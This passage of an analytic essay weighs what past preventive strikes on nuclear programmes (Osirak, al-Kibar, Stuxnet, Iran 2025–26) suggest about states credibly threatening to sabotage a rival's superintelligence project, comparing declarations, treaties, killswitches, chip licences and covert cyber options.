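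Admirers of the raid argue that it kept Iraq from getting a bomb before the Gulf War of 1991. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that it caused much delay, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses new Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme in 1981 and that the attack led it to start one in secret. On this account, the programme was grossly inefficient, but within a decade Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

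The raid also made the work harder. Iraq had to take a slower technical route, and Fuhrmann and Kreps note that France refused to give its nuclear programme any more help. So the attack removed one path to a bomb and gave Iraq's leaders a stronger reason to look for another. How much it sped them up depends on when they would have ordered a weapons programme without it. According to the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, they wanted Osirak for the know-how they would need if they ever acquired an uninspected reactor that was better for making plutonium. That suggests they were at least keeping open the option of building a weapon.

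After the raid Begin announced that Israel would not allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against it, and said that the attack set a precedent for every future Israeli government. This policy, known as the Begin doctrine, is in Schelling's terms a fairly loose reputational commitment, because Israel's leaders still decide who counts as an enemy and when a programme has gone too far. For example, Israel never attacked Algeria's nuclear plants, although Algeria may have wanted a bomb and was not friendly to Israel. Fuhrmann argues that this was partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

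### Syria and Stuxnet

Syria had fought Israel repeatedly and had good reason to think that the doctrine applied to it, but it secretly built a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. If the doctrine influenced Syria at all, it seems to have encouraged secrecy more than restraint.

When Israeli intelligence found the reactor, Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the Air Force could do so easily, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback". He declined. Israel attacked in September 2007 without first threatening to do so, and did not publicly admit the raid until 2018.

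Israel and the United States could both have destroyed the Syrian reactor, and neither had committed itself to attacking this particular one. They chose differently mainly because a Syrian bomb would have threatened Israel far more than the United States. The Begin doctrine may have added some pressure on Olmert, but he feared a Syrian bomb so much that he hardly needed that pressure to act.

The raid wrecked the reactor, and Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. Few foreign leaders condemned Israel, and Syria did not retaliate. Israel's silence probably helped, since it left Syria free to play down what had happened. The attack worked very well as denial, but it doesn't show that threats of denial deter, because Syria had received no specific warning.

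The attack on Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet worm was even more secret. The American and Israeli governments probably created the worm, though neither has officially admitted it. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope needed for reactors and bombs. Stuxnet changed the machines' speed until some broke, while sending the operators normal readings so that the failures looked like ordinary faults. Iran replaced about a thousand centrifuges and continued enriching uranium.

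Stuxnet could not have deterred Iran before security researchers exposed it in 2010. By then Iran knew that its enemies could reach its most sensitive plant and were willing to damage it. Within two years it was also enriching uranium at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. The worm delayed the programme somewhat without starting a war, which is roughly what MAIM's proponents hope covert sabotage will do, but it did not persuade Iran to stop.

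### Iran since June 2025

Iran has faced more threats against its nuclear programme than any other country. President Obama said that "all options are on the table", and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said more bluntly that he would never let Israelis "live in the shadow of annihilation". At the United Nations in 2012, Netanyahu drew a red line on a cartoon of a bomb to mark the point where Iran would have enough medium-enriched uranium to make one weapon after further processing.

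Iran stayed below that line by converting some of the uranium into a form that is harder to enrich further. This is probably the best historical evidence that a stated threshold can restrain a nuclear programme, although heavy sanctions and the approaching negotiations may also explain Iran's restraint. Iran kept adding centrifuges, which the red line did not cover. In 2015 it accepted tighter limits in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent usually used in weapons.

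In March 2025 President Trump threatened to bomb Iran if it did not make a new nuclear deal, and he later said he had given it sixty days. Israel attacked on 13 June, the sixty-first day by Trump's count and two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again. The United States joined the attack on 22 June. Trump had staked some of his reputation on the deadline, but he could have extended it, as leaders often do. Israel had the Begin doctrine and had issued warnings for decades, but it had passed up many earlier opportunities to attack.

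The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. Estimates of how long this delayed the nuclear programme differed even within the American government. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency suggested a few months, but in July 2025 the Pentagon put the delay at up to two years.

The bombing also reduced what outsiders could see. On 12 June 2025 Iran had told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the campaign began that morning. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Braut-Hegghammer had warned in 2011 that attacks could drive a programme underground and give the rest of the world a false sense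 of security.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials. *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) lists Trump's aims, which now ranged from destroying Iran's ballistic missile capabilities to making sure it could never have a nuclear weapon. Even without nuclear weapons, Iran could do serious harm in return. It struck targets that included Gulf states and attacked ships to close the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil.

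Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire in April and a memorandum that the US and Iranian presidents signed on 17 June. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) sets out its terms. Iran repeated its promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and agreed in principle to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. The United States promised to end its sanctions. Both sides promised not to threaten or use force against each other, and agreed to negotiate a final nuclear deal within sixty days, a deadline they could extend. About two weeks after the announcement, the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated.

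In July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) reported that American intelligence analysts did not expect further bombing to change Iran's position and had concluded that the United States and Iran were stuck between war and peace. ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cited experts who thought Iran might still hold enough uranium enriched to 60 per cent for up to ten bombs after further processing.

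By November Iran was raising the prospect of enriching to 90 per cent, according to *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (Stephen N R). It told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reported. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) quotes four Western governments calling such behaviour "stonewalling". In early December the talks were stalled, the two sides were still exchanging strikes, and the United States said it was blockading Iranian ports. *Iran live updates* (ABC News, 2026) quoted the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, as saying there was "no trust".

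Hendrycks and Khoja used Iran to illustrate preemption, and the comparison has held up for that purpose. Two governments attacked a programme they feared, though nothing forced them to, and then attacked again. Iran has not tested a bomb, and might have been closer to one without the attacks. But Iran is a discouraging example of deterrence. The earlier threats failed, and eighteen months of intermittent attacks have not produced a settlement that either side keeps. Much of the trouble may be that Iran has had no believable promise that the attacks would end if it complied.

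### Attacks that governments decided against

A list of attacks leaves out the cases where governments were free to attack and chose not to. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy was deeply worried that China would get the bomb. American officials considered destroying Chinese nuclear sites with tactical nuclear weapons or sending Taiwanese saboteurs. They decided against an attack, partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The United States had made no public threat, so China's leaders had no ultimatum to respond to.

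In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, after the IAEA had found irregularities at its plants and sought special inspections. William Perry, the US defence secretary during the 1994 crisis, later said that the US government was "prepared to risk a war to stop it". South Korea had considered raiding the main nuclear site, Yongbyon, as early as 1991. The worry was again the consequences of an attack, since North Korea could have started a devastating war on the peninsula.

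Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, and the country tested a bomb in 2006. Fear of attack may have contributed to the agreement, but the United States also offered something that North Korea wanted. Perry's remark is good evidence of American resolve, but we can infer little from it about what North Korea's leaders believed at the time.

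Other governments have also come close to attacking a rival's nuclear facilities. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. Indian officials held back partly because they feared international condemnation. In 1967, Egypt had plans to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear facility. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant, but the United States was unenthusiastic.

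### Did governments need to bind themselves to attack?

None of the attackers had done more to commit itself to attacking than stake its reputation. They attacked because they judged attacking better than waiting, which supports the claim by MAIM's proponents that sabotage can be in the attacker's interest.

The easiest targets had features we would expect from the condition for unbound action. Iraq's and Syria's programmes each depended on a single facility, and neither country was about to build a bomb or could do much to Israel in return. Where retaliation looked more damaging, as with China and North Korea, unbound governments usually chose not to act. Iran is a partial exception, because it had several sites and obvious ways to retaliate.

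In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tested statistically what made this more likely. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if the two states had previously been in a violent conflict, if the state with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests conflicted. The prospect of military retaliation did not deter states, and apparently fear of international condemnation didn't either.

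The last two results fit awkwardly with the individual cases. India worried about condemnation, Bush worried about blowback, and American officials thought the consequences of attacking China or North Korea would be too severe. Part of the explanation may be that the data include attacks that governments considered but did not carry out. A concern that stops leaders after they have planned an attack will not show up as a reason to avoid planning one. The data are also limited because such cases are rare, although Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis in 2020 and got the same estimate for the effect of violent conflict.

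In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps argued from their findings that an attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage implied, mainly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. That changed for Israel in 2024, when the two countries exchanged direct strikes, and Israel launched its campaign the following year. Fuhrmann and Kreps also warned that an attack would probably not work well, because Iran had spread out its facilities, might have hidden some, and had the expertise to rebuild. The missing plant at Isfahan closely fits this warning.

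Fuhrmann observes that every strike against a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democratic one, even though Australia, Britain, France and India all built nuclear weapons or considered it. This is awkward for MAIM, which needs China to be willing to attack an American project at least as much as it needs the United States to be willing to attack a Chinese one. But autocracies may mostly have lacked the opportunity. Those four democracies had few enemies who could have stopped them, and Egypt and Pakistan did consider attacking democratic rivals.

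### Did the targets stop?

Knowing that a rival is willing to attack does not guarantee that a state will stop its nuclear programme. Iraq kept building after an Iranian air raid, Syria built a reactor a generation after Israel announced the Begin doctrine, and Iran has continued through threats, cyberattacks and two bombing campaigns.

Threats fail less often than these cases suggest, because a list of attacks leaves out any government that never started a nuclear programme for fear of being bombed. Iran's restraint under the 2012 red line and North Korea's freeze are possible successes, and there may be others that nobody can identify.

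The targets that held back also stood to gain from an agreement, or at least had the prospect of one. According to Braut-Hegghammer's brief, Iran, Iraq and Libya each offered at some point to trade nuclear capabilities for better relations with the United States. Threats may have made such offers more likely, but they did not produce a lasting halt without a bargain.

Disbelief in the threats also does not easily explain these failures. Iraq may have doubted that Israel would attack, and Syria apparently counted on secrecy. But by late 2025 Iran could not have doubted that Israel and the United States were willing to bomb it, since they had just done so. It would have learned very little from a firmer commitment to attack. Its leaders seem to have thought that giving up enrichment was worse than risking another attack, or would not prevent one.

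### How far the comparison with AI holds

Most of these targets could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the United States and China can. Fuhrmann found that states have sometimes considered attacking a nuclear-armed rival's nuclear facilities. Some American officials called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking Chinese sites during the border crisis of 1969. Neither country attacked. Iraq did, firing Scud missiles at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona in 1991, though they missed widely. Iraq was already under heavy American bombardment, so it had less to lose than a government deciding whether to start a war. This evidence suggests that an unbound government may well be willing to sabotage a weaker rival's project, but it includes no case of a government bombing a nuclear-armed rival's key facility in peacetime.

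A reactor is also easier to recognise than a dangerous training run. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology has visible facilities with a narrow range of uses, while civilian and military AI are very hard to separate and often work in the same way. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether the AI running there is answering customers' questions or designing its successor. Intelligence failed badly even in the nuclear cases. In 1991 the United States failed to bomb some Iraqi nuclear facilities because nobody in Washington knew where they were, or even that they existed.

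The stage of the target's programme also matters. Braut-Hegghammer hypothesises that a state with little nuclear infrastructure may give up after an attack because rebuilding is too expensive. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and has more people with an interest in doing so, so an attack might even speed up the programme. The strikes that caused useful delays came long before the target was close to a bomb, when they were also hardest to justify.

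American and Chinese AI developers already have the skills to build frontier models, so both countries look more like Iran than Syria. Their supply of advanced chips is more vulnerable, much as Iraq was vulnerable when it relied on France. An attack that cut off that supply might cause a long delay, while one that only destroyed computers could leave the victim with the means to rebuild and a new reason to hurry.

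## How could a government bind itself to respond, and would its rival see it?

No government that attacked a nuclear programme had committed itself with anything firmer than its reputation. A government that wanted to commit itself more firmly to acting against an AI project would have several options, from making a speech to building a machine that responds automatically.

Four tests help to compare them. As Schelling's examples showed, the rival must be able to see the commitment, and it must be hard to undo. Both sides must also be able to observe its trigger, because otherwise the threatening state can pretend that nothing has happened, and the racing state can count on that. Finally, the commitment should outlast the leader who made it, because a superintelligence project may run for years and an American president may leave office after four.

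### Declarations, laws and treaties

The simplest device is a public declaration. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) describes American officials telling newspapers that they were developing information warfare against senior Russian leaders, to deter Moscow from meddling in the 2020 election. The article treats this as a way for the administration to bind itself.

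But a leader who is willing to look weak can still retreat. President Obama warned in August 2012 that Syria would cross a red line if it used chemical weapons. Syria used them, and Obama accepted a Russian-brokered deal to remove the weapons instead of striking. *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* (War on the Rocks, 2023) lists his threat among failed attempts at coercion. The declaration seems to have mattered less than who was president. In 2017, after another chemical attack, President Trump ordered a cruise missile strike on a Syrian airbase, although he had opposed a strike in 2013.

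A law stays in force when leaders change, and a legislature has to hold a visible vote to repeal it, but legislatures seldom order a war in advance. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 requires the American president to inform Congress promptly of any threat to Taiwan, then leaves the president and Congress to decide what to do. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 is worded more firmly, and says that the state "shall employ non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification run out. However, China's leaders would judge when those possibilities had run out. A law against a foreign superintelligence project would leave even more to the government's discretion, because the government would also control the secret intelligence about whether the project had gone too far.

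The most famous treaty commitment is Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. Every member must then assist, but only by taking "such action as it deems necessary". *Willfully Vague*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), explains that the drafters chose this wording because the United States had reservations about its military obligations. According to CEPA's *NATO's Response to Aggression*, any of the 32 members can veto a motion to invoke the article, and a member could vote for the motion and then offer only verbal support. The allies have invoked it once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

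Article 5 does well on three of the tests. Anyone can read it, an armed attack is usually hard to miss, and it has survived more than seventy years of elections. It does badly on the remaining test because a member can avoid fighting without undoing the commitment. If Article 5 has deterred anyone, that is probably due more to the troops and joint plans behind it than to its wording.

### What proposed halts would oblige states to do

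Some proposals for an international halt on superintelligence omit enforcement. The short public statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025 calls for a prohibition but does not say what should happen to a country that ignores it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, addressed enforcement directly in *Time* magazine in 2023. According to MIRI, he wrote that a moratorium's signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", which asks them to be willing to strike but does not oblige them to.

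*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, contains the most detailed text. Its draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large AI training runs and keeps most AI chips in monitored buildings. Outside those buildings, nobody could hold more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Both sides could observe a hidden warehouse of chips much more easily than an intelligence recursion. But the draft also bans some kinds of research, and a few people with ordinary computers might be able to do some of it unnoticed.

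The enforcement clause permits members to act but does not oblige them to. If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules, a member "may undertake Protective Actions". These include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, and members should try sanctions and other measures first, except in emergencies. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, can recommend Protective Actions but cannot order them.

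The clause reduces the losses an attacker can expect, but adds no penalty for standing aside. The other members agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate for it. In the earlier example, early sabotage averted an average loss of 8 but carried an expected loss of 12. If the treaty spared the attacker enough condemnation, sanctions and retaliation to bring that 12 down to 7, even a government with nothing binding it would go ahead. But the most dangerous retaliation would come from the country whose project had just been wrecked, and since that country had already broken the treaty to build superintelligence, it might well break its promise not to retaliate.

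Scher and colleagues say that similar agreements often leave the threat of force implicit. They spell it out because they consider deterrence central to whether the treaty would work. Hendrycks and colleagues would agree on this point, since one of their objections to a voluntary moratorium is that states will break a treaty with no threat of force behind it.

The draft is stricter about procedure. A member that faces a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council calls for an inspection, the member must admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Council can only do so by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block an inspection of its own sites. A state must give twelve months' notice to leave the treaty, and one that leaves must give up its large chip clusters and can still face Protective Actions. A new leader would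 find it hard to escape these terms quietly. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

### Handing the decision to officers or machines

In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. This made retaliation more certain, but his government kept the instructions secret, so Soviet leaders could hardly take them into account. A standing order for a cyber command to attack a rival's data centres would have the same problem, because the rival couldn't inspect it. The next president could also cancel it with a new order. A joint body of several governments would be more visible and harder for one leader to overrule, but governments that join such bodies like to keep a veto, as NATO and the draft treaty show.

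In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, the RAND strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme form of automatic response, which he called a doomsday machine. A computer would be connected to devices that could destroy all human life. If its sensors detected, say, five nuclear bombs exploding over the United States, the computer would set off the devices, and nobody could intervene.

Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. The doomsday machine did well on the first five, perhaps better than any real weapon, but he rejected it because nobody could control it. He thought one had to consider the consequences of a failure, however unlikely, and a failure of this machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Giving a human being the final decision did not change his mind, because he doubted that any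 government would want to give a few people that power.

Kahn also described a version of the doomsday machine that would enforce a long list of prohibitions on Soviet actions, which is closer to what an automatic threat against AI projects would need. No instrument can detect an intelligence recursion the way a sensor can detect a nuclear explosion, and somebody would have to define in advance exactly what counted as one. Automatic sabotage would do far less damage than a doomsday machine. But if the sabotage could start a nuclear war, Kahn's objection still partly applies, because a false alarm would start the sequence with nobody able to stop it.

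The Soviet Union came closest to building an automatic response. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in the mid-1980s, could launch the country's missiles after an attack had killed its leaders. The leaders had to activate it first, during a crisis. If it then detected signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and could not reach the high command, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would broadcast the order to fire as they flew over the country. Soviet planners had considered leaving out the officers but decided against it.

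The Soviet government never announced Perimeter, which is odd for a state that wanted to deter its enemies, and the Western public learned of it only in 1993. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, later said it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch on Perimeter and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning turned out to be true. On this account, the system was useful even though it was secret and so could not signal anything to an enemy.

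### Preparations, off-switches and expiring licences

A government can also spend money on visible preparations, such as deploying missiles that can reach data centres, rehearsing attacks on them, or protecting its own power grid against retaliation. Its rival can see much of this, the money can't be recovered, and the equipment will remain under the next leader. But none of these preparations commits the government to attack in response to a specific event, and it may still prefer not to. Protecting the grid does reduce the damage the government would suffer from retaliation if it attacked.

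Hendrycks and colleagues mention "joint off-switches" once, as a multilateral form of sabotage, and don't explain how they would work. Scher and colleagues give a little more detail. They suggest, as an optional addition to their treaty, that American and Chinese officials could install killswitches in each other's chip clusters, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's clusters.

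A killswitch makes sabotage more likely to work but does not bind its owner to use it. In the late stage of the earlier example, sabotage had only a 0.1 chance of stopping the project, too low to justify the loss of 12 from carrying it out. If a killswitch raised that chance to 0.8, it would avert an average loss of 72, and a government would choose to use it without any prior commitment. A racing state that expected this would stop, because racing would lose it 2 on average. This assumes that the dangerous AI still runs on the chips with the switch, and that the racing state has not disabled it. The racing state would also hold a switch, and might use it in revenge. Either government might also be tempted to use its switch in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

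Scher and colleagues' other suggestion comes closer to binding a government. New AI chips would work only while several countries kept approving their licences. If a government did nothing, the licences would expire and the chips would shut down. It could still back down, but only by renewing the licence of a rival it had accused of racing. The weak point is the technology. Scher and colleagues doubt that the security features of today's chips would hold against a determined state, and a country that makes its own chips could leave out the licensing locks.

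| Device | Can the rival see it? | Is it hard to undo? | Can both sides observe the trigger? | Does it survive a new leader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public declaration | Yes | No | Only if it names something visible | Weakly |
| Statute | Yes | Fairly, since repeal takes a vote | Usually the government judges | Yes |
| Treaty clause | Yes | Leaving is slow, but members may not have to act | Chips yes, research much less | Yes |
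| Delegated authority | Only if the government reveals it | No, for a single government | Depends on the orders | Only if the new leader keeps it |
| Automatic response | Only if the owner can prove it exists | Yes, if nobody can switch it off | Explosions yes, a recursion no | Yes |
| Visible preparations | Mostly | The money is gone, but the choice remains | There is no trigger | Mostly |
| Joint off-switch | Yes | Depends on how well it resists tampering | There is no trigger | Yes |
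| Expiring chip licence | Yes | Backing down requires a renewal | The expiry date yes, the violation less so | Yes |

### Why covert sabotage is hard to threaten

The table assumes that the threatening state can say what it would do. With covert sabotage it often can't, because a rival that learns of a particular method can usually block it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to improve their cyberattacks so that they can avoid resorting to missile strikes. They suggest poisoning training data, corrupting a model's weights or disrupting the software that deals with faulty chips, and note that training runs are unpredictable enough to provide cover for such attacks.

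Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, explain why this is a general problem. Some weapons, unlike tanks, can stop working once the enemy learns about them, because they depend on a weakness that the enemy could repair. During the 1960s the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully and kept this secret. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviet Union found countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of its lost tracking ability. A government can announce that it has a secret weapon and refuse to describe it, but an enemy has good reason to think the claim is a lie.

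Green and Long suggest that a state deciding whether to reveal a weapon should ask how easily it could replace the weapon and how easily the enemy could counter it. In the early 1980s the United States allegedly had an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING, designed to interfere with Soviet military command. It was irreplaceable and probably easy to counter, so it made sense to hide it. But in 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces would probably be slow to change their procedures. *Conceal or Reveal?*, a later article by Green and Long, likewise finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability that they could duplicate and that the enemy might fail to counter.

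By these criteria, a government should hide a flaw it has found in a rival's training software, because the rival might patch it in an afternoon. It can safely advertise its missiles, since data centres are hard to move and everybody knows that missiles can hit them. But the government would be very reluctant to use the missiles and fairly willing to exploit the flaw, so the threat it can display convincingly is one it would probably not carry out.

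A government can partly solve this problem by revealing what a weapon can do while hiding how it works. The United States seems to have managed this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviet Union learn that stealth was real and fed it false technical details, and in 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had developed a countermeasure. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this approach and adds that complete secrecy also has a military drawback, since crews who never practise with a weapon in realistic conditions may use it badly. For AI sabotage, a government might show that it can ruin a training run at its own test site. The rival would then know that such sabotage was possible, but not whether it would work in the rival's own data centres, which it would need to believe for the threat to be credible.

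Cyber capabilities also expire, which is a problem for any long-term commitment to use them. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) describes how an attacker must find a way into a particular network and often build a tool for that target alone. A routine update can then shut the attacker out. The paper quotes General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, saying that its tools "rarely last 6 months". A government that passed a law requiring it to sabotage a rival's project might therefore have no working tool when it had to act. Since 2019, AI has made it faster to find weaknesses, but the racing state can also use AI to find and repair them.

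Borghard and Lonergan point out another drawback of cyberattacks that matters a good deal for MAIM. Spying on a network and sabotaging it often depend on the same access, which an attack tends to expose. The threatening state would therefore lose some of its view of the rival's project just when it most needed to know whether the attack had worked. Borghard and Lonergan think considerations like these make states slow to escalate in cyberspace, which reduces the risk of war but also weakens a threat that depends on willingness to escalate.

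### Signals that only the rival can see

A government may be able to send a signal without publicity. *Swaggering in Cyberspace* (Neuman and Poznansky, 2016) proposes that a government privately tell its rival about one flaw in the rival's systems that the government could have exploited. Giving up this valuable tool shows that the government cares about the dispute and suggests that it has others at least as good. Because nothing becomes public, the rival can back down without humiliation.

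This is a sunk-cost signal, so it might correct a racing state's mistaken belief that its rival is unconcerned, but it does not bind the government that sends it to respond. Neuman and Poznansky accept that revealing one flaw may help the rival find others, and that the rival may misunderstand the message. They also doubt that cyber threats can win large concessions, and say that the United States would not give up Hawaii to avoid a power blackout. A government may value its bid for superintelligence even more than Hawaii, so their doubt may apply here too.

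Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* that even covert attacks can convey resolve, and mention President Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia. O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, summarises their case studies of Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan. Leaders who intervened secretly were probably serious, because doing so used up resources, risked a larger conflict and exposed them to trouble at home if the operation became public.

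O'Rourke finds this mostly persuasive but points out that open intervention involves more of all three. An enemy could therefore read secrecy as a sign that the leader was afraid to do anything bigger. She counted 66 covert American attempts to change a foreign regime during the Cold War and only 6 overt ones. She thinks the stakes in most of the covert cases were too low to justify an invasion. Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that if open action is out of the question, the enemy will compare a covert operation with doing nothing, and so take it seriously.

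That answer suits the United States and China quite well, since each could regard an open attack by the other as nearly unthinkable. But a covert attack shows that a government is willing to make covert attacks, and O'Rourke asks how it could show willingness to do anything more. MAIM depends on the racing state believing that missiles might follow if hacking fails. The weapons and fighters in Angola and Afghanistan were also hard for the other side to overlook, whereas sabotage disguised as a faulty chip would have to leave some trace that the racing state could recognise and the public could not. Engineers who find the trace will probably fix the vulnerability that the sabotage exploited.

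### Binding oneself to decide

A government that won't promise to attack can still promise to make a decision. Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty obliges members to consult whenever any one of them thinks a member's security is threatened. Members can accept such a subjective trigger because a mistake leads to an unnecessary meeting, whereas mistakenly triggering sabotage could lead to a war. Because an intelligence recursion is hard to observe, a promise to follow a procedure suits it much better than a promise to attack.

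Procedures can also make it harder for a government to do nothing by default. After the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, Congress required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying. President Trump did so twice in 2017, then refused in October and left the agreement the following May. The law did not require him to leave, but it kept him from putting off the question indefinitely. A similar law on AI might give the president ten days to decide whether and how to respond after intelligence agencies report that a rival has crossed a threshold.

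In the earlier example, a government that waited for the middle stage before attacking gained 2 on average, as long as it noticed that stage in time. If it had only an even chance of noticing, waiting would be worth 1. A procedure that raised the chance to nine in ten would make waiting worth 1.8. The racing state would then be more likely to face an attack, though in the example it would race through the middle stage even if it were certain to be attacked. Making governments decide on the record can also backfire, because if the president formally considers the evidence and chooses to do nothing, the racing state learns that it can continue.

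The strongest kind of procedure sets a default response that takes effect unless somebody stops it. When the UN Security Council endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, it allowed any participant to complain that Iran had seriously broken its promises. UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. The complaint alone started this process, so Iran didn't have to agree that it had done anything wrong. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. By then the arrangement had lasted ten years and several changes of government.

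Even so, Iran did not give way, and Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions. Governments can also accept a default like this more easily for sanctions than for sabotage, because they can lift sanctions if the complaint turns out to be wrong. Cutting off chip exports would be the nearest equivalent to sanctions for AI.

Any procedure has to finish before the racing state builds its superintelligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a member ten days to answer questions about its conduct. Scher and colleagues cut this to five because AI moves so quickly, and think even five may be too many. If a recursion takes months, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, there would be time for an explanation, an inspection and a decision. If it takes days, as Abecassis thinks possible, the racing state might have its superintelligence before the explanation was due.

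## Does keeping discretion make the threat unbelievable?

Governments dislike promising to fight, so a state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project will probably keep the freedom to decide later whether to act. Critics of MAIM see this freedom as a weakness because the rival can advance in steps too small to justify a response, and a government that is free to wait will keep finding reasons to wait.

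Strategists call these small advances salami tactics, a phrase usually credited to Mátyás Rákosi, who led Hungary's communists after the Second World War and removed his opponents a slice at a time. Schelling illustrated the method with a child whose parents have forbidden swimming. The child sits on the bank with their feet in the water, then stands up, then wades about, and soon the parents are shouting not to go out of sight. The parents could have enforced the rule at any time, but each step was only slightly worse than the one they had just allowed.

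Pakistan's nuclear programme shows how reasons to wait can accumulate. In 1984 President Reagan warned Pakistan's leader, Zia ul-Haq, not to enrich uranium above 5 per cent, a level suitable for power stations but not bombs, but Pakistan did so anyway. In 1985 Congress made aid to Pakistan conditional on the president certifying every year that the country had no nuclear explosive device. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, kept certifying this until 1989, because keeping Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan was more urgent. Bush refused in 1990, after the Soviet army had left.

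Dan Altman, a political scientist who has written about nuclear nonproliferation red lines with Nicholas Miller, argues that red lines are easiest to get round when they are arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or impossible to verify. Reagan's limit was fairly arbitrary, since uranium enriched to 6 per cent is not much more dangerous than uranium enriched to 5. Netanyahu's 2012 red line for Iran was incomplete, because it covered enriched uranium but not the centrifuges that make it. An intelligence recursion is a less arbitrary threshold, because research done without humans differs in kind from research done with a few. But it is imprecise and hard to verify, and a racing state could avoid crossing it by leaving some humans nominally in charge.

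### Too late and too gradual

MIRI objects that a red line at fully automated AI research leaves almost no margin for error, because once AI systems capable of a recursion are at work, it is almost too late to respond. Nobody would bomb a company for having thousands of AI agents write ordinary software. But if the company moved those agents to AI research, they might soon produce something decisive, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. MIRI thinks a rival would need to watch more closely and react faster than seems feasible.

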